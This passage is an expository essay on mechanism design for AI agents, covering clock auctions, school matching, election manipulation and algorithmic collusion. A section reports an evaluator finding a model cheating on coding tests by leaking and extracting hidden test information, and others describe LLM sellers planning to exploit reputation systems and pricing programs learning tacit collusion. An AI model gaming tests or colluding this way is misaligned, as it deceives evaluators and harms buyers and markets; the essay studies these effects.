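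A strategy is obviously dominant if it passes the first kind of comparison at every point where a participant could depart from it. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy. Write s for the strategy, s′ for a departure, r for what everyone else does and u for the participant's payoff. Ordinary dominance means that u(s, r) ≥ u(s′, r) for every r. Obvious dominance means that

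min u(s, r) ≥ max u(s′, r)

at each point where s and s′ first differ. The minimum and the maximum each range over every r that is still possible, so they can come from different cases. This makes the condition harder to satisfy but easier to check.

Li also proved that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that someone with only a partial understanding of the rules could recognise as dominant. In a second-price auction, a bidder either wins and pays no more than their bid, or loses and pays nothing. The same is true of a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, but there the equilibrium strategy is to bid above one's value. A bidder who remembers only the range of results can't tell the two auctions apart, and so can't be sure that bidding their true value is best. A language model that recalls advice about auctions instead of working out the best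 bid could also confuse the two, and follow advice meant for the other auction.

Li later distinguished three kinds of reasoning that a mechanism can require. Contingent reasoning means working through what others might do without being able to see it, as in the choice between $10 and $11. Forward planning means thinking about one's own later decisions. Belief formation means working out what others believe and so how they will act, as a first-price auction requires. A sealed second-price auction requires only contingent reasoning, while a clock auction requires none of the three, because a bidder only has to compare leaving now with staying for one more step.

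### A clock and a series of offers

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, tested whether these demands also cause language models to make mistakes. All three researchers had worked on the comparison of seven auctions. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which that comparison had also included, and Gemma 27B, a smaller model whose weights Google publishes.

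The auctions again had three bidders, private values of up to $49 and one chance to bid. In the sealed version, the average bid fell short of the bidder's value by $0.50 for Claude, $1.60 for Gemini, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma. Zhu and colleagues then ran the same auction with a clock that raised the price by 50 cents at a time and didn't show when rivals left. The shortfalls shrank to about $0.10, $1.20, $0.50 and $0.30, respectively. Sealed bids occasionally missed the value by $10 or $20, which almost never happened with the clock.

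Overbids and underbids cancel out in these averages, so Claude's shortfall of $0.50 doesn't mean that its typical bid was within 50 cents of its value. A clock auction also stops when one bidder remains, so there is no record of when the winner would have left. If an agent would have stayed far too long, it wins and its mistake isn't counted, which makes bidding in the clock auction look more accurate than it was. But neither effect could explain an improvement as large as Gemma's.

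For the matching experiment, Zhu and colleagues created markets of four students and four schools with one seat each. Each student agent read its true preferences, its priority at every school and a ranking of the schools that most applicants seemed to favour. In the ordinary version of deferred acceptance, it then submitted a full list of schools. On average, Gemini's lists put 8 percent of the six possible pairs of schools in the wrong order, compared with 6 percent for Claude, 3 percent for Gemma and 1 percent for GPT-4o. One wrong pair out of six is 17 percent, so more than half of Gemini's lists must have had no errors.

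The simpler version offered schools one at a time. Students A and B had the two highest priorities at every school, with A first at W and Y and B first at X and Z. The organiser asked A whether W was its favourite of the remaining schools. If A said yes, it got W at once. If A said no, it could still get W later, so it lost nothing by honestly saying no. The organiser then asked A about Y, and B about X and Z. If both students said no every time, A's favourite had to be X or Z and B's had to be W or Y, so both could have their favourites. C and D divided the last two schools in the same way.

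All four models answered every question truthfully. There is no human result for comparison, because Zhu and colleagues knew of no earlier test of such a version of deferred acceptance on people or machines. This version also works only when schools' priorities are compatible in a particular way, as they were here. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski have shown that deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version in general, and a city's priorities, based on siblings, distance and lottery numbers, are not guaranteed to meet the condition.

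### What a perfect score can show

The agents could have scored zero without any strategic reasoning. In the one-at-a-time version, an agent might be told that its preference order was Y, W, Z, then be asked whether Y was its favourite of those three schools. It could answer by looking back a few lines, without understanding why the offer was safe or how the matching worked. Zhu and colleagues, who were surprised by the result, acknowledge that the models may have made reasoning errors that a yes-or-no answer can't reveal.

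However, agents submitting a full list could also have copied their true order, which they had in front of them, so those that got it wrong had changed it. Both versions mentioned priorities and popular schools, which gave agents the same temptation to act strategically. But the one-at-a-time version asked questions of fact, such as "is Y your favourite?", which an agent could answer strategically only by answering falsely, whereas submitting a ranking is a strategic choice. The one-at-a-time prompts also explained the consequences of each answer.

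Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same question under a rule that penalises honest answers. If models still answered honestly, their perfect score would be evidence of accurate reading rather than an understanding of incentives. Researchers could also offer agents a place and let them accept or refuse it, without asking about favourites. A designer who only wants truthful reports may not care which explanation is right, as long as the real agents also have a settled preference order to look up.

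Zhu and colleagues also chose models they expected to make mistakes. They left out the most capable reasoning models because strong reasoning might hide the difficulties they wanted to study, and because they expect such models to master these auctions soon. This is a sensible way to study why models fail, but it means the experiment can't show how much a clock would help the agents people are likely to use in 2026.

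### Prompts that help and prompts that distract

Switching to a clock format changes several things at once, so Zhu and colleagues also tested different instructions under the original rules. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Version | Average bid minus value | Pairs of schools in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid or full list, standard instructions | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| Clock, or one school at a time | −$0.49 | 0.0% |
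| Payoff tree | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| Statement of why honesty is safe | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| "What will the others do?" | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| "What do the others think you will do?" | −$3.47 | 9.1% |
| Think one rejection ahead | – | 7.8% |
| Think two rejections ahead | – | 5.1% |

The payoff tree set out what would happen on each branch, which in the auction meant after winning and after losing. It roughly halved the errors in both settings and, in the auction, produced about 70 percent of the improvement that the clock did. Claude was the exception, bidding slightly lower than before.

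In the matching market, a short statement of why honesty is safe worked even better. The error rate dropped almost to zero when students were told that a rejection only sends them on to another school and never removes them from consideration. People seem to respond less to explanations. Zhu and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Gonczarowski and others in which a new description of deferred acceptance improved participants' understanding of why honesty was safe but changed their behaviour only modestly. The two explanations were worded differently, so the comparison is loose.

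Prompts about other participants usually led to more errors. Gemma's error rate in the matching market rose from 3 to 14 percent when it was asked what others expected it to do. These prompts had little effect on Gemini, which improved slightly in the matching market. Asking agents to think one rejection ahead raised GPT-4o's error rate from 1 to 5 percent and Gemma's from 3 to 13, but hardly affected the other two models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the errors come less from an inability to reason than from reasoning about things the mechanism has already made irrelevant.

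The results fit that conclusion, but they don't cleanly separate Li's three demands. The payoff tree for the auction, meant to help with contingent reasoning, ended with the "key insight" that a bid doesn't determine the winner's payment, which was also the point of the statement about honesty. The paper's appendix lists a prompt that rejections "redirect, never eliminate" among the forward-planning prompts, although the main text treats nearly the same words as a description of the mechanism. If that prompt counted as forward planning, the category would contain one of the most helpful prompts as well as some of the most harmful. The experiment shows more securely that explaining why honesty is safe helps these models, while inviting them to outguess their rivals often doesn't.

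The same sensitivity could hurt a principal who describes their own character to an agent. When Zhu and colleagues told agents to be risk-averse, the average shortfall in sealed bids grew from $2.67 to $4.71, and the error rate in the matching market rose from about 4 to 19 percent. The error rate of GPT-4o, previously the most accurate model there, rose from 1 to 21 percent. Honest reporting is the best strategy in both mechanisms however much someone dislikes risk, so an agent should submit the same report for a cautious principal as for a bold one. The researchers didn't give these instructions to agents in the simpler versions. Doing so would test whether a clock auction protects an agent from a misleading prompt.

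### Describing a sealed bid as a clock

Shah and colleagues tested how much of the clock's benefit comes from its description. They kept the sealed second-price auction but told bidders that each bid would serve as an automatic exit price in a simulated clock auction. The same bids still led to the same winner and price. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average value, and the share of bids within 2 percent of the bidder's value.

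| Model | Error, standard wording | Error, clock wording | Near-truthful bids, standard wording | Near-truthful bids, clock wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% | 37% |
| Gemma 27B | 26.3% | 13.5% | 6% | 22% |

The clock wording helped GPT-4o on both measures. It slightly reduced Claude's average error, mainly by replacing overbids with small underbids, but far fewer of Claude's bids were truthful. Gemini got worse, with its error nearly doubling. Shah and colleagues argue that Gemini was already close to truthful, so they would not expect it to gain. That could explain why it didn't improve, but not why its error increased.

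People respond differently to a clock. In Li's laboratory experiment, about half the sealed bids followed the dominant strategy, compared with about two thirds of the decisions under a clock, and the clock's advantage persisted over repeated rounds. A later experiment with students in Berlin, the source of the clock wording, divided this advantage into parts. After the first three rounds, about half of the improvement came from showing participants a clock after they had submitted sealed bids. Almost 40 percent came from seeing rivals leave during the auction. Letting people make their decisions live, which makes the strategy obvious in Li's sense, accounted for only about 12 percent, and this could have been chance.

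In the first round, the Berlin students who would later see a clock display did no better than those in an ordinary sealed auction, while those in a live clock auction did much better. The display helped people only once they had watched it run. The language models were never shown the clock running, so any improvement came from the wording alone. GPT-4o also didn't learn from the feedback it got in other sealed auctions. A clock may therefore help models and people for different reasons, even where it moves both towards honest bidding.

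The Berlin students at first bid too little in every format, and came to overbid habitually only in the ordinary sealed auction. Models that bid too little in a single auction may therefore be more like beginners than like the experienced participants who supply most of the human data.

### Simple rules for capable agents

A clock auction can't make a model more truthful if it already bids its value. GPT-5-mini, which bid almost perfectly in sealed auctions, never completed a clock auction, so the supposedly simple format was harder for it to use. A clock auction also gives agents more chances to make a mistake. If the price rises in 50-cent steps, a bidder with a value of $25 faces about 50 decisions, and an agent with a 1 percent chance of wrongly leaving at each step would drop out too early about 40 percent of the time. An organiser could let agents name their exit price in advance, but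 that would make it a sealed auction again.

Simpler rules are also unavailable in some settings where models still need help. Li proved that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can produce the results of top trading cycles with three or more participants. Language-model agents misreported more under top trading cycles than under the other strategy-proof rules. In common-value auctions, where even GPT-5-mini made large errors, bidders have no dominant strategy that a simpler rule could make obvious.

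One argument for simple rules applies however well bidders reason. In a sealed second-price auction, an auctioneer who sees a top bid of $10 and a second bid of $8 can invent a bid of $9.90 and charge the winner almost $2 more. The winner can't detect this because it never sees the other bids. Li proved that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are exactly those an organiser can offer when each participant can hold the organiser only to promises that the participant can check. In *Credible Mechanisms*, Akbarpour and Li (2018) studied when an auctioneer who could cheat undetected would still prefer to follow the rules. Among the revenue-maximising auctions they studied, in which only winners pay, the ascending auction was the only strategy-proof one with this property.

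Simple rules may also let principals check agents that might be far better at auctions than the principals are. Suppose the vase is worth $10 to the principal and the agent leaves the clock auction at $7. That one decision shows the principal that the agent was wrong, since staying for another step could not have cost anything. If the agent made a sealed bid of $7 in a second-price auction, the principal could see that the bid wasn't truthful, but might accept a plausible story about the rivals' likely bids. In a first-price auction, $7 could be the right bid, and the principal would have to judge the agent's beliefs about its rivals.

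Most of this benefit comes from strategy-proofness, which gives the principal a correct answer to compare with the agent's report. Obviousness adds an explanation of why that answer is correct, which the principal can follow without knowing any auction theory. Neither helps if the agent has misunderstood what the principal wants. The argument is also untested, because these experiments measured how well agents bid, not how well people spot agents' mistakes. But it would hold even for an agent that could bid well without a clock auction, because it depends on the principal's limits rather than the agent's.

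## Checking every possible manipulation

Under a strategy-proof rule, no false report gets an agent a better result than the true one. Under many other rules, some false report would do better, but people often fail to find it. An AI agent with a copy of the rules can run them on every report it could submit and choose the one with the best result. How much it gains depends on how many reports there are to try and on what it knows about everyone else's.

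### Six lists for one student

Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 rank them A, B, C, and student 3 ranks them B, A, C. School A gives priority to student 2, then 1, then 3, while school B gives priority to student 1, then 3, then 2. The table shows which school student 1 would get with each list they could submit, if the other two students submitted their true rankings.

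| Student 1's list | Place under the Boston mechanism | Place under deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (true) | C | B |
| A, C, B | C | C |
| B, A, C | B | B |
| B, C, A | B | B |
| C, A, B | C | C |
| C, B, A | C | C |

If everyone is honest under the Boston mechanism, student 2 gets A and student 3 gets B in the first step. Both seats are final, so student 1 ends up at C. Student 1 could get B by ranking it first, because student 1 has higher priority there than student 3. Under deferred acceptance, student 3 holds B only provisionally. When A rejects student 1, student 1 applies to B and displaces student 3. Student 1 therefore gets B with an honest list, and no other list would do better.

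There are n! ways to rank n schools, which comes to 6 for three schools, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. No family would check millions of lists by hand, but a program that tried a million per second would finish in under four seconds. Under the Boston mechanism, the agent needs to try only ten lists, each with a different school first. If any list would get a student into a school, so would a list with that school first, because applying earlier can only help.

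These trials are only as reliable as the agent's knowledge of the priorities and the other students' lists. If student 2 had listed C first, student 1 would have got A with an honest list and lost that seat by lying. Suppose A is worth 10 to student 1, B is worth 6 and C is worth nothing, and student 2 lists A first with probability p. The honest list then gives student 1 an average value of 10(1 − p), while the list with B on top gives a certain 6. Lying is better on average only if p is above 0.4. More computing power can't reveal p, so an agent would have to estimate it from past admissions or from what families say about the schools. The language models that gained from lying under the Boston mechanism didn't face this problem, because Hoshino and colleagues told them everyone's true ranking.

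### Why elections always leave a lie to find

A city can remove the profitable lies in this example by switching to deferred acceptance. Organisers of elections with three or more candidates cannot do the same, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule.

An election with three voters shows how manipulation can arise. From best to worst, the first voter ranks the candidates P, Q, R, the second Q, R, P, and the third R, P, Q. Two of the three voters prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. Suppose the rule elects any candidate who would beat each rival in a two-way vote. No candidate does so here, so the rule must choose some other way. Suppose it picks P, the second voter's least favorite. If that voter reports R, Q, P instead, R beats both rivals by two votes to one and must win, which the voter prefers. Had the rule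 picked Q or R, the voter who ranks that candidate last could have gained by misreporting in the same way.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that other kinds of voting rules can be manipulated too. Their theorem assumes that voters may rank the outcomes in any order. It doesn't apply to deferred acceptance, where students are assumed to care only about their own seat, or to the second-price auction, where every bidder is assumed to prefer paying less. Where such restrictions are unrealistic, as in most elections, a designer can only hope that voters will rarely find or use the lies that would benefit them.

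### Difficulty as protection

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed that computation could provide this protection. They argued that a rule might be open to manipulation in principle, but that working out how to manipulate it takes too long to be practical. They assumed a voter who already knows how everyone else will vote, so that calculation was the only obstacle.

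Most familiar voting rules failed the test. One was the Borda count, which with four candidates gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for fourth. Suppose the other votes give P 7 points, Q 9, R 4 and S 4, and the last voter's true ranking is P, Q, R, S. If that voter ranks them honestly, Q beats P by 11 points to 10.

Bartholdi and colleagues' method fills in the ballot from the top. It puts P first, which brings P's total to 10 points, and then finds a candidate who can take second place without overtaking P. Second place would bring Q to 11 points but R to only 6, so R goes second. S goes third and reaches 5, Q goes last and stays on 9, and P wins. With ten candidates, the method needs at most 45 such checks, while trying every possible ballot would mean testing 3.6 million rankings. It either finds a ballot that elects the chosen candidate or proves that none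 exists. It also works for plurality voting, in which only first places count, and for Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by the rivals they beat in two-way votes.

The method fails under a variant of Copeland's rule that chess federations use to rank players. This variant breaks ties by adding up the scores of the rivals each tied candidate defeated. Moving a candidate up the ballot can therefore help a competitor who beat that candidate, so a voter can't safely fill one place at a time. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a successful ballot exists is NP-complete. It is quick to check whether a given ballot succeeds, but no known method finds a successful one quickly in every case.

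This protection is quite limited, because the proof shows only that some elections are hard to manipulate, and only if the number of candidates can keep growing. With five candidates, a program can try all 120 rankings under any rule. Large elections may be easy too, if the hard cases are rare. Toby Walsh concluded in 2011, from tests of simple shortcuts, that voters can usually manipulate the Borda count easily. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz studied elections in which every ranking is equally likely. They proved that, for any rule that isn't close to one of the unmanipulable exceptions, the share of elections open to manipulation shrinks no faster than polynomially as the numbers of voters and candidates grow. The minimum share they guarantee is tiny, but it means that none of these rules can make opportunities for manipulation exponentially rare as elections grow.

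### Voting on the basis of a poll

Real voters have, at best, polls to go on when judging how others will vote. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how well a program could manipulate an election with only that much information. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks of 26 sizes, each for one of eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. They used committee-sized elections because a single vote almost never changes the result of a large one.

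A network received one voter's true preferences and one of six kinds of information about the other voters, such as how many first-place votes each candidate would get, and then chose a ranking to submit. Holliday and colleagues measured the voter's gain over submitting an honest ballot as a fraction of the difference in value to that voter between the best and worst candidates.

Even fairly small networks could manipulate the Borda count profitably with limited information. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots, was much more resistant, although a voter with full information could manipulate it quite profitably. The two most resistant rules overall compare candidates two at a time. One of them, minimax, elects the candidate whose worst defeat against any single rival is smallest.

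How well the networks could manipulate a vote depended heavily on what a poll revealed. In two of the three ways that Holliday and colleagues generated voters' preferences, networks learned to gain by manipulating each of the eight rules when they knew only which candidate would win each two-way contest. Knowing the exact margins seldom helped much more. With six candidates, first-place totals were almost useless except under plurality voting. An organiser who publishes only those totals before a committee votes would therefore help a manipulator less than one who publishes the two-way results.

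The experiment also included Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. Manipulating it is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as the chess problem above, if the number of candidates can grow. Networks still learned to manipulate it in the same two kinds of elections. This is consistent with the hardness result, since six candidates allow only 720 rankings, but it means the result gives a committee little assurance against manipulation. In the third kind of election, where voters preferred candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map of opinions, even the best networks could not profit from manipulating Nanson's rule or minimax.

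Those networks could only vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for language models, which would read the rule, the other ballots and their own preferences in words. It contains 600 elections with five voters and up to five candidates, and a program has tried every possible ballot in each. In half of the elections the voter can gain by lying; the other half test whether a model lies even when lying wouldn't help. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published the benchmark without results for any language model, so it is still unknown how often models would find the lies that help.

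In their baselines, a ballot chosen at random improved the result in 22 percent of the cases where a profitable lie existed. Among the five rules, this rate ranged from 13 percent under the Borda count to 30 percent under instant-runoff voting. The order of difficulty was reversed for Holliday and colleagues' networks. Instant-runoff voting seems to allow many successful lies, but a voter who has seen only a poll, and not the other ballots, has few clues to which lies will work. In small elections, then, keeping ballots secret protects against manipulation better than using a complex rule. An agent that can write and run code could reproduce the exhaustive search in a few lines, but it would still need the other voters' ballots.

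### Rules that need participants to fail

Some designs use computational difficulty for more than deterring participants from lying. In the early 2000s, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used it to criticise the revelation principle. The proof of that principle moves the participants' calculations into the rules, which means the organiser must do them instead.

Conitzer and Sandholm constructed settings in which that calculation is NP-complete. The organiser can instead choose a rule that leaves the calculation to one participant, who gains by solving it and reporting accordingly. The organiser then does as well as under the best truthful rule if the participant succeeds, and strictly better if the participant fails. More capable agents would remove this advantage in these settings, but the organiser would still be no worse off than under the best truthful rule.

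*A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) develops a model without such a floor. One person wants another to grant a request, such as a patient asking a doctor for a treatment, and supports it with answers the other can't check. The person who decides on the request first publishes the conditions that the answers must meet. If applicants were perfectly rational, they would read the conditions and give whatever answers met them, so the conditions would screen out nobody.

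Glazer and Rubinstein assumed instead that people start from their true answers. If those answers break a condition, they change the one answer that the condition specifies and check again. If the new answers also fail, they return to their true answers and try another broken condition. When they run out of conditions to try, they give their true answers and get turned down. The designer has to write conditions that lead deserving applicants, and no one else, to acceptable answers.

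Suppose an employer asks applicants for a yes or no on each of three scenarios, and wants only those who have the same attitude to all three. If the condition is "your second and third answers must match your first", every liar can see how to pass. The employer could instead arrange the questions in a circle and require that, whenever two neighbouring answers differ, the next one match the second of the pair. Under both conditions, only three yeses or three noes pass.

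An applicant whose true answers are yes, no, no finds that the first and third differ, so the second should be yes. But changing it gives yes, yes, no, which also breaks the condition, because the second and third answers now differ and the first should be no. Continuing this way leads to no, yes, no; then no, yes, yes; then no, no, yes; then yes, no, yes; and back to yes, no, no. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies". All six kinds of undeserving applicant get stuck in it, while honest, consistent applicants are accepted.

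An agent could defeat it by trying all eight combinations. With 20 questions there would be about a million, which a program could still try quickly, and once one answer sheet was accepted, every later applicant could copy it. Glazer and Rubinstein explicitly assume that applicants have little time and no expert advice, and their model depends on this. They didn't claim that the procedure describes people exactly, though their own experiments supported its main features.

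Glazer and Rubinstein (2014), in *Complex Questionnaires*, went further and looked for questionnaires that people with a limited understanding of the decision rule could not cheat on. If the questionnaire is complex enough, honest applicants get the outcome the designer wants and cheating almost never succeeds. Both results depend on applicants filling in the form without a capable agent. A tax office or school committee that can't count on this would have to go back to checking the facts.

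### Agents that look for weaknesses unasked

An agent that can find a manipulation may not look for one. The clearest evidence that some do comes from tests of AI models on programming tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the length of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The result depended mainly on how METR treated cheating, which it defined as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies to score better without solving the task as intended.

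Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust. It reported detecting cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

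A programming test, like a mechanism, turns actions into payoffs by a fixed rule, and GPT-5.6 Sol found actions that scored without doing what the rule was meant to reward. In one of the two examples METR describes, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the secret tests. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both times it obtained information that the test was supposed to keep from it. In a sealed-bid auction, an election or a school match, the corresponding information would be the other participants' reports, and their secrecy is the main obstacle to lying. Unlike submitting a false ranking, reading the sealed reports attacks the procedure from outside. Strategy-proofness removes the incentive to submit a false ranking, but it doesn't stop an agent from using what it reads for other purposes.

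A few long tasks can change the estimate a lot, so the gap between 11 and 270 hours doesn't measure how often the model cheated. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate of cheating. Software tests are also unusual because a hidden answer is often on the same computer as the agent.

Evidence closer to trade comes from *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), which simulated a marketplace where language-model sellers built up reputations with buyers. The researchers checked the sellers' plans for signs that they meant to exploit weaknesses in the reputation system, which the sellers had not been told to do. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, when a good reputation would no longer be worth anything. About 43 percent planned to exploit the opening rounds, before buyers' feedback could affect them. The sellers largely ignored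 weaknesses that offered little gain. This evidence is about plans rather than actual sales, but the plans closely followed the incentives.

Evidence from platforms' actual rules is harder to find. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a study of ride-hailing, reports that no earlier work had let AI drivers read a platform's real rules and then checked whether the drivers exploited them.

### Large markets and unequal players

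Even an agent that checks every possible manipulation may find none that gains it much. For example, in an auction of many identical items where every winner pays the highest losing bid, a bidder who wants two items can bid low on the second to try to lower the price of the first. This may work with five bidders, but with thousands, one person's bid hardly ever sets the price, so the expected gain shrinks towards zero.

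Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish call a rule "strategy-proof in the large" if the gain from the best lie approaches zero as the number of participants grows, with the others' reports drawn independently from some distribution. The auction of identical items meets this definition, as do many rules that aren't strategy-proof in the ordinary sense. The Boston mechanism meets neither definition, because a student who is rejected by an oversubscribed first choice loses the chance of a popular second choice, however many other students there are.

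AI agents could make even small gains from lying matter. People ignore a gain of a few cents because finding it takes effort, but an agent that can search with almost no effort may take it. If the gain is small because a single report barely moves the price, one such lie would do little damage. But many agents telling the same lie at once could shift the price, and they would no longer be independent in the way the definition requires.

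*A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) studies a large market with n students and n schools, where preferences and priorities are drawn at random. If each school has one seat and everyone is honest, about 63 percent of students get their first choice, because every school that anyone ranks first admits one of the students who ranked it first. When everyone plays strategically, the equilibrium share falls towards zero in proportion to 1/log n. The decline is slow, since going from a thousand students to a million only halves the share. School authorities might not notice it because, as in Boston, families may not list their favourite school first.

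Some students can gain even when fewer get their first choice. In the worked example, when student 1's agent lies, student 1 moves from C to B and student 3 drops from B to C. Deferred acceptance would have produced the same assignment. Student 1 had priority at B and had lost the seat only because the agent reported truthfully.

Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez analysed the general case by dividing students into sincere ones, who always report the truth, and sophisticated ones, who choose their best list given what everyone else does. In equilibrium under the Boston mechanism, a sincere student keeps full priority only at their first choice and comes behind sophisticated students at every other school. Sophisticated students therefore do at least as well in their best equilibrium as under deferred acceptance. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of experiments and real school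 systems, likewise reports that manipulable rules lead to widespread strategic behaviour, often at the expense of less informed or less sophisticated participants.

Giving everybody a capable agent would turn the sincere students into sophisticated ones. If they also knew one another's preferences, the best equilibrium for students would be the deferred-acceptance assignment, and well-advised families would lose their advantage. Some honest families would not welcome this change. In the example, student 3 also reports truthfully, and holds B only as long as student 1 doesn't find the lie.

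Even if every family had an agent, however, some agents might be better than others. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* cites a 2026 experiment by Anthropic in which people delegated trades to AI agents and the stronger models systematically did better. Agents in a real city also wouldn't know every family's preferences, so some would guess wrongly and waste a choice. Deferred acceptance produces the same assignment without anyone having to guess, so it is a better remedy for a city than hoping that everyone's agent is equally good.

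### Running the search before launch

Organisers can use the same computing power as participants, and they can use it first. Paul Dütting and colleagues did this when they trained neural networks to act as auctions. Such a network receives all the bids and decides who wins and what each bidder pays. Training rewards it for revenue and penalises it for the amount a bidder could gain by lying:

gain = E[ max over b of u(b, v₋ᵢ) − u(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ]

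Here vᵢ is the bidder's true value, v₋ᵢ is the other bidders' true values, and u is the bidder's payoff from a bid, judged by the true value. The average covers many sets of values, and the maximum covers every bid b the bidder might make. A strategy-proof auction scores exactly zero. During training, a second program searches for the maximum by starting from several false bids and adjusting each in the direction that increases the payoff. This search can miss a more profitable false bid, so a score near zero is good evidence, but not proof, that an auction is hard to manipulate.

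For elections, the score can't reach zero everywhere because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but a search can still compare voting rules, as Holliday and colleagues did. Other researchers train voting rules from examples, as Dütting's team did with auctions. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind could not adapt to elections in which some voters are hostile or the number of candidates changes, and develops a network design meant to handle both.

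A school authority could run a simpler test on last year's applications, treating the submitted lists as true. It would move one school at a time to the top of one student's list, rerun the match, and count the students who would have got a school they had originally ranked above the one they were given. For the 15,135 students in the Boston records, with ten schools on each list, this would take at most about 150,000 runs. Families who had listed schools strategically would distort the count, since their lists don't show what they wanted.

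The authority has a large advantage over any participant because it holds everybody's lists, but it can only test the moves it thinks of. A program that only reorders lists will never detect an applicant who registers twice, or an agent that has found a way to read the other lists before the deadline.

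## Learning from repeated play

Advertising auctions run continuously, whereas school matches happen once a year. Banchio and Skrzypacz calculate in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) that the New York Times website alone would have sold more than 25 million slots a day in November 2021, at one advertisement per page. The same bidding programs can compete thousands of times a day in such auctions and adjust their bids to earlier results, so a bid affects both the current auction and what rivals' programs do next.

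Suppose two bidders each value an item at $1, and both know it. In a single first-price auction, each would outbid the other until both offered almost $1. If they meet every day, both do better by offering 5 cents and winning half the time, provided each expects the other to respond to a higher bid by raising its own later bids. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the bidders keep the price down without an agreement. Sellers can keep prices up in the same way. An organiser who analysed only the single auction would not predict this.

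### Q-learning and regret

Q-learning is a simple way for a program to learn from payoffs. For each action it could take, the program keeps an estimate of everything it will earn from now on if it takes that action next. After bidding b and receiving a payoff r, it updates the estimate for that bid:

new Q(b) = (1 − α) · Q(b) + α · [r + γ · max Q]

Here α is the learning rate (the weight on the latest result), γ is the weight on future rewards, and max Q is the highest estimate for any bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz mostly used α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99.

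Suppose an item is worth 1 to each of two bidders, both bid 0.30, and a coin toss breaks the tie. One bidder is a program whose estimate for a bid of 0.30 is 35, its highest for any bid. If it wins, it earns 0.70, and the new estimate is 0.95 × 35 + 0.05 × (0.70 + 0.99 × 35), or 35.0175. If it loses, the estimate falls to 34.9825. The two changes cancel out over time, so 35 is the stable estimate for a bid that earns 0.35 per auction on average. The estimates for all other bids do not change. The program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one.

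Other programs aim for low regret. Regret is the payoff an algorithm lost by not playing the single best fixed action in hindsight:

regret = max over b of Σ u(b, t) − Σ u(bₜ, t)

In this formula, bₜ is the bid in auction t, and u is the payoff from a bid against the rivals' actual bids in that auction. Suppose a bidder values each of three items at $10, can bid $2, $5 or $8, and pays its own bid if it wins. The highest rival bids are $4, $7 and $3. Bids of $5, $5 and $8 gain $5, $0 and $2, or $7 in total. Bidding $5 every time would have gained $10, so the regret is $3, or $1 per auction. A regret-minimising rule guarantees that the average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows, whatever the rivals do.

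The definition holds the rivals' bids fixed, so it leaves out how the rivals would have reacted to a bidder who always offered $5. This matters a great deal when the same programs bid against each other repeatedly.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

The best-known evidence that programs can learn to collude comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who had Q-learning programs set prices against each other. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) later reused the same market for language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Customers choose between the products or buy neither, and seller 1's share of them is

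e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. In the equilibrium of a single round, both sellers charge 1.47 and earn about 22 per 100 potential customers. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 on each. If one seller stays at 1.92 and the other cuts to 1.65, the cutter earns about 41 and its rival about 20.

A price cut is therefore profitable if the rival doesn't respond. But if the rival responds with competitive pricing, the price cutter gains about 7 in the first round and then loses about 11 in every round of the price war.

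Calvano and colleagues found that their pricing programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. Their profits were typically 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A price cut set off a limited period of punishment through low prices, after which prices gradually climbed back. The programs took past prices into account and learned this response over hundreds of thousands of rounds, without being programmed to do it.

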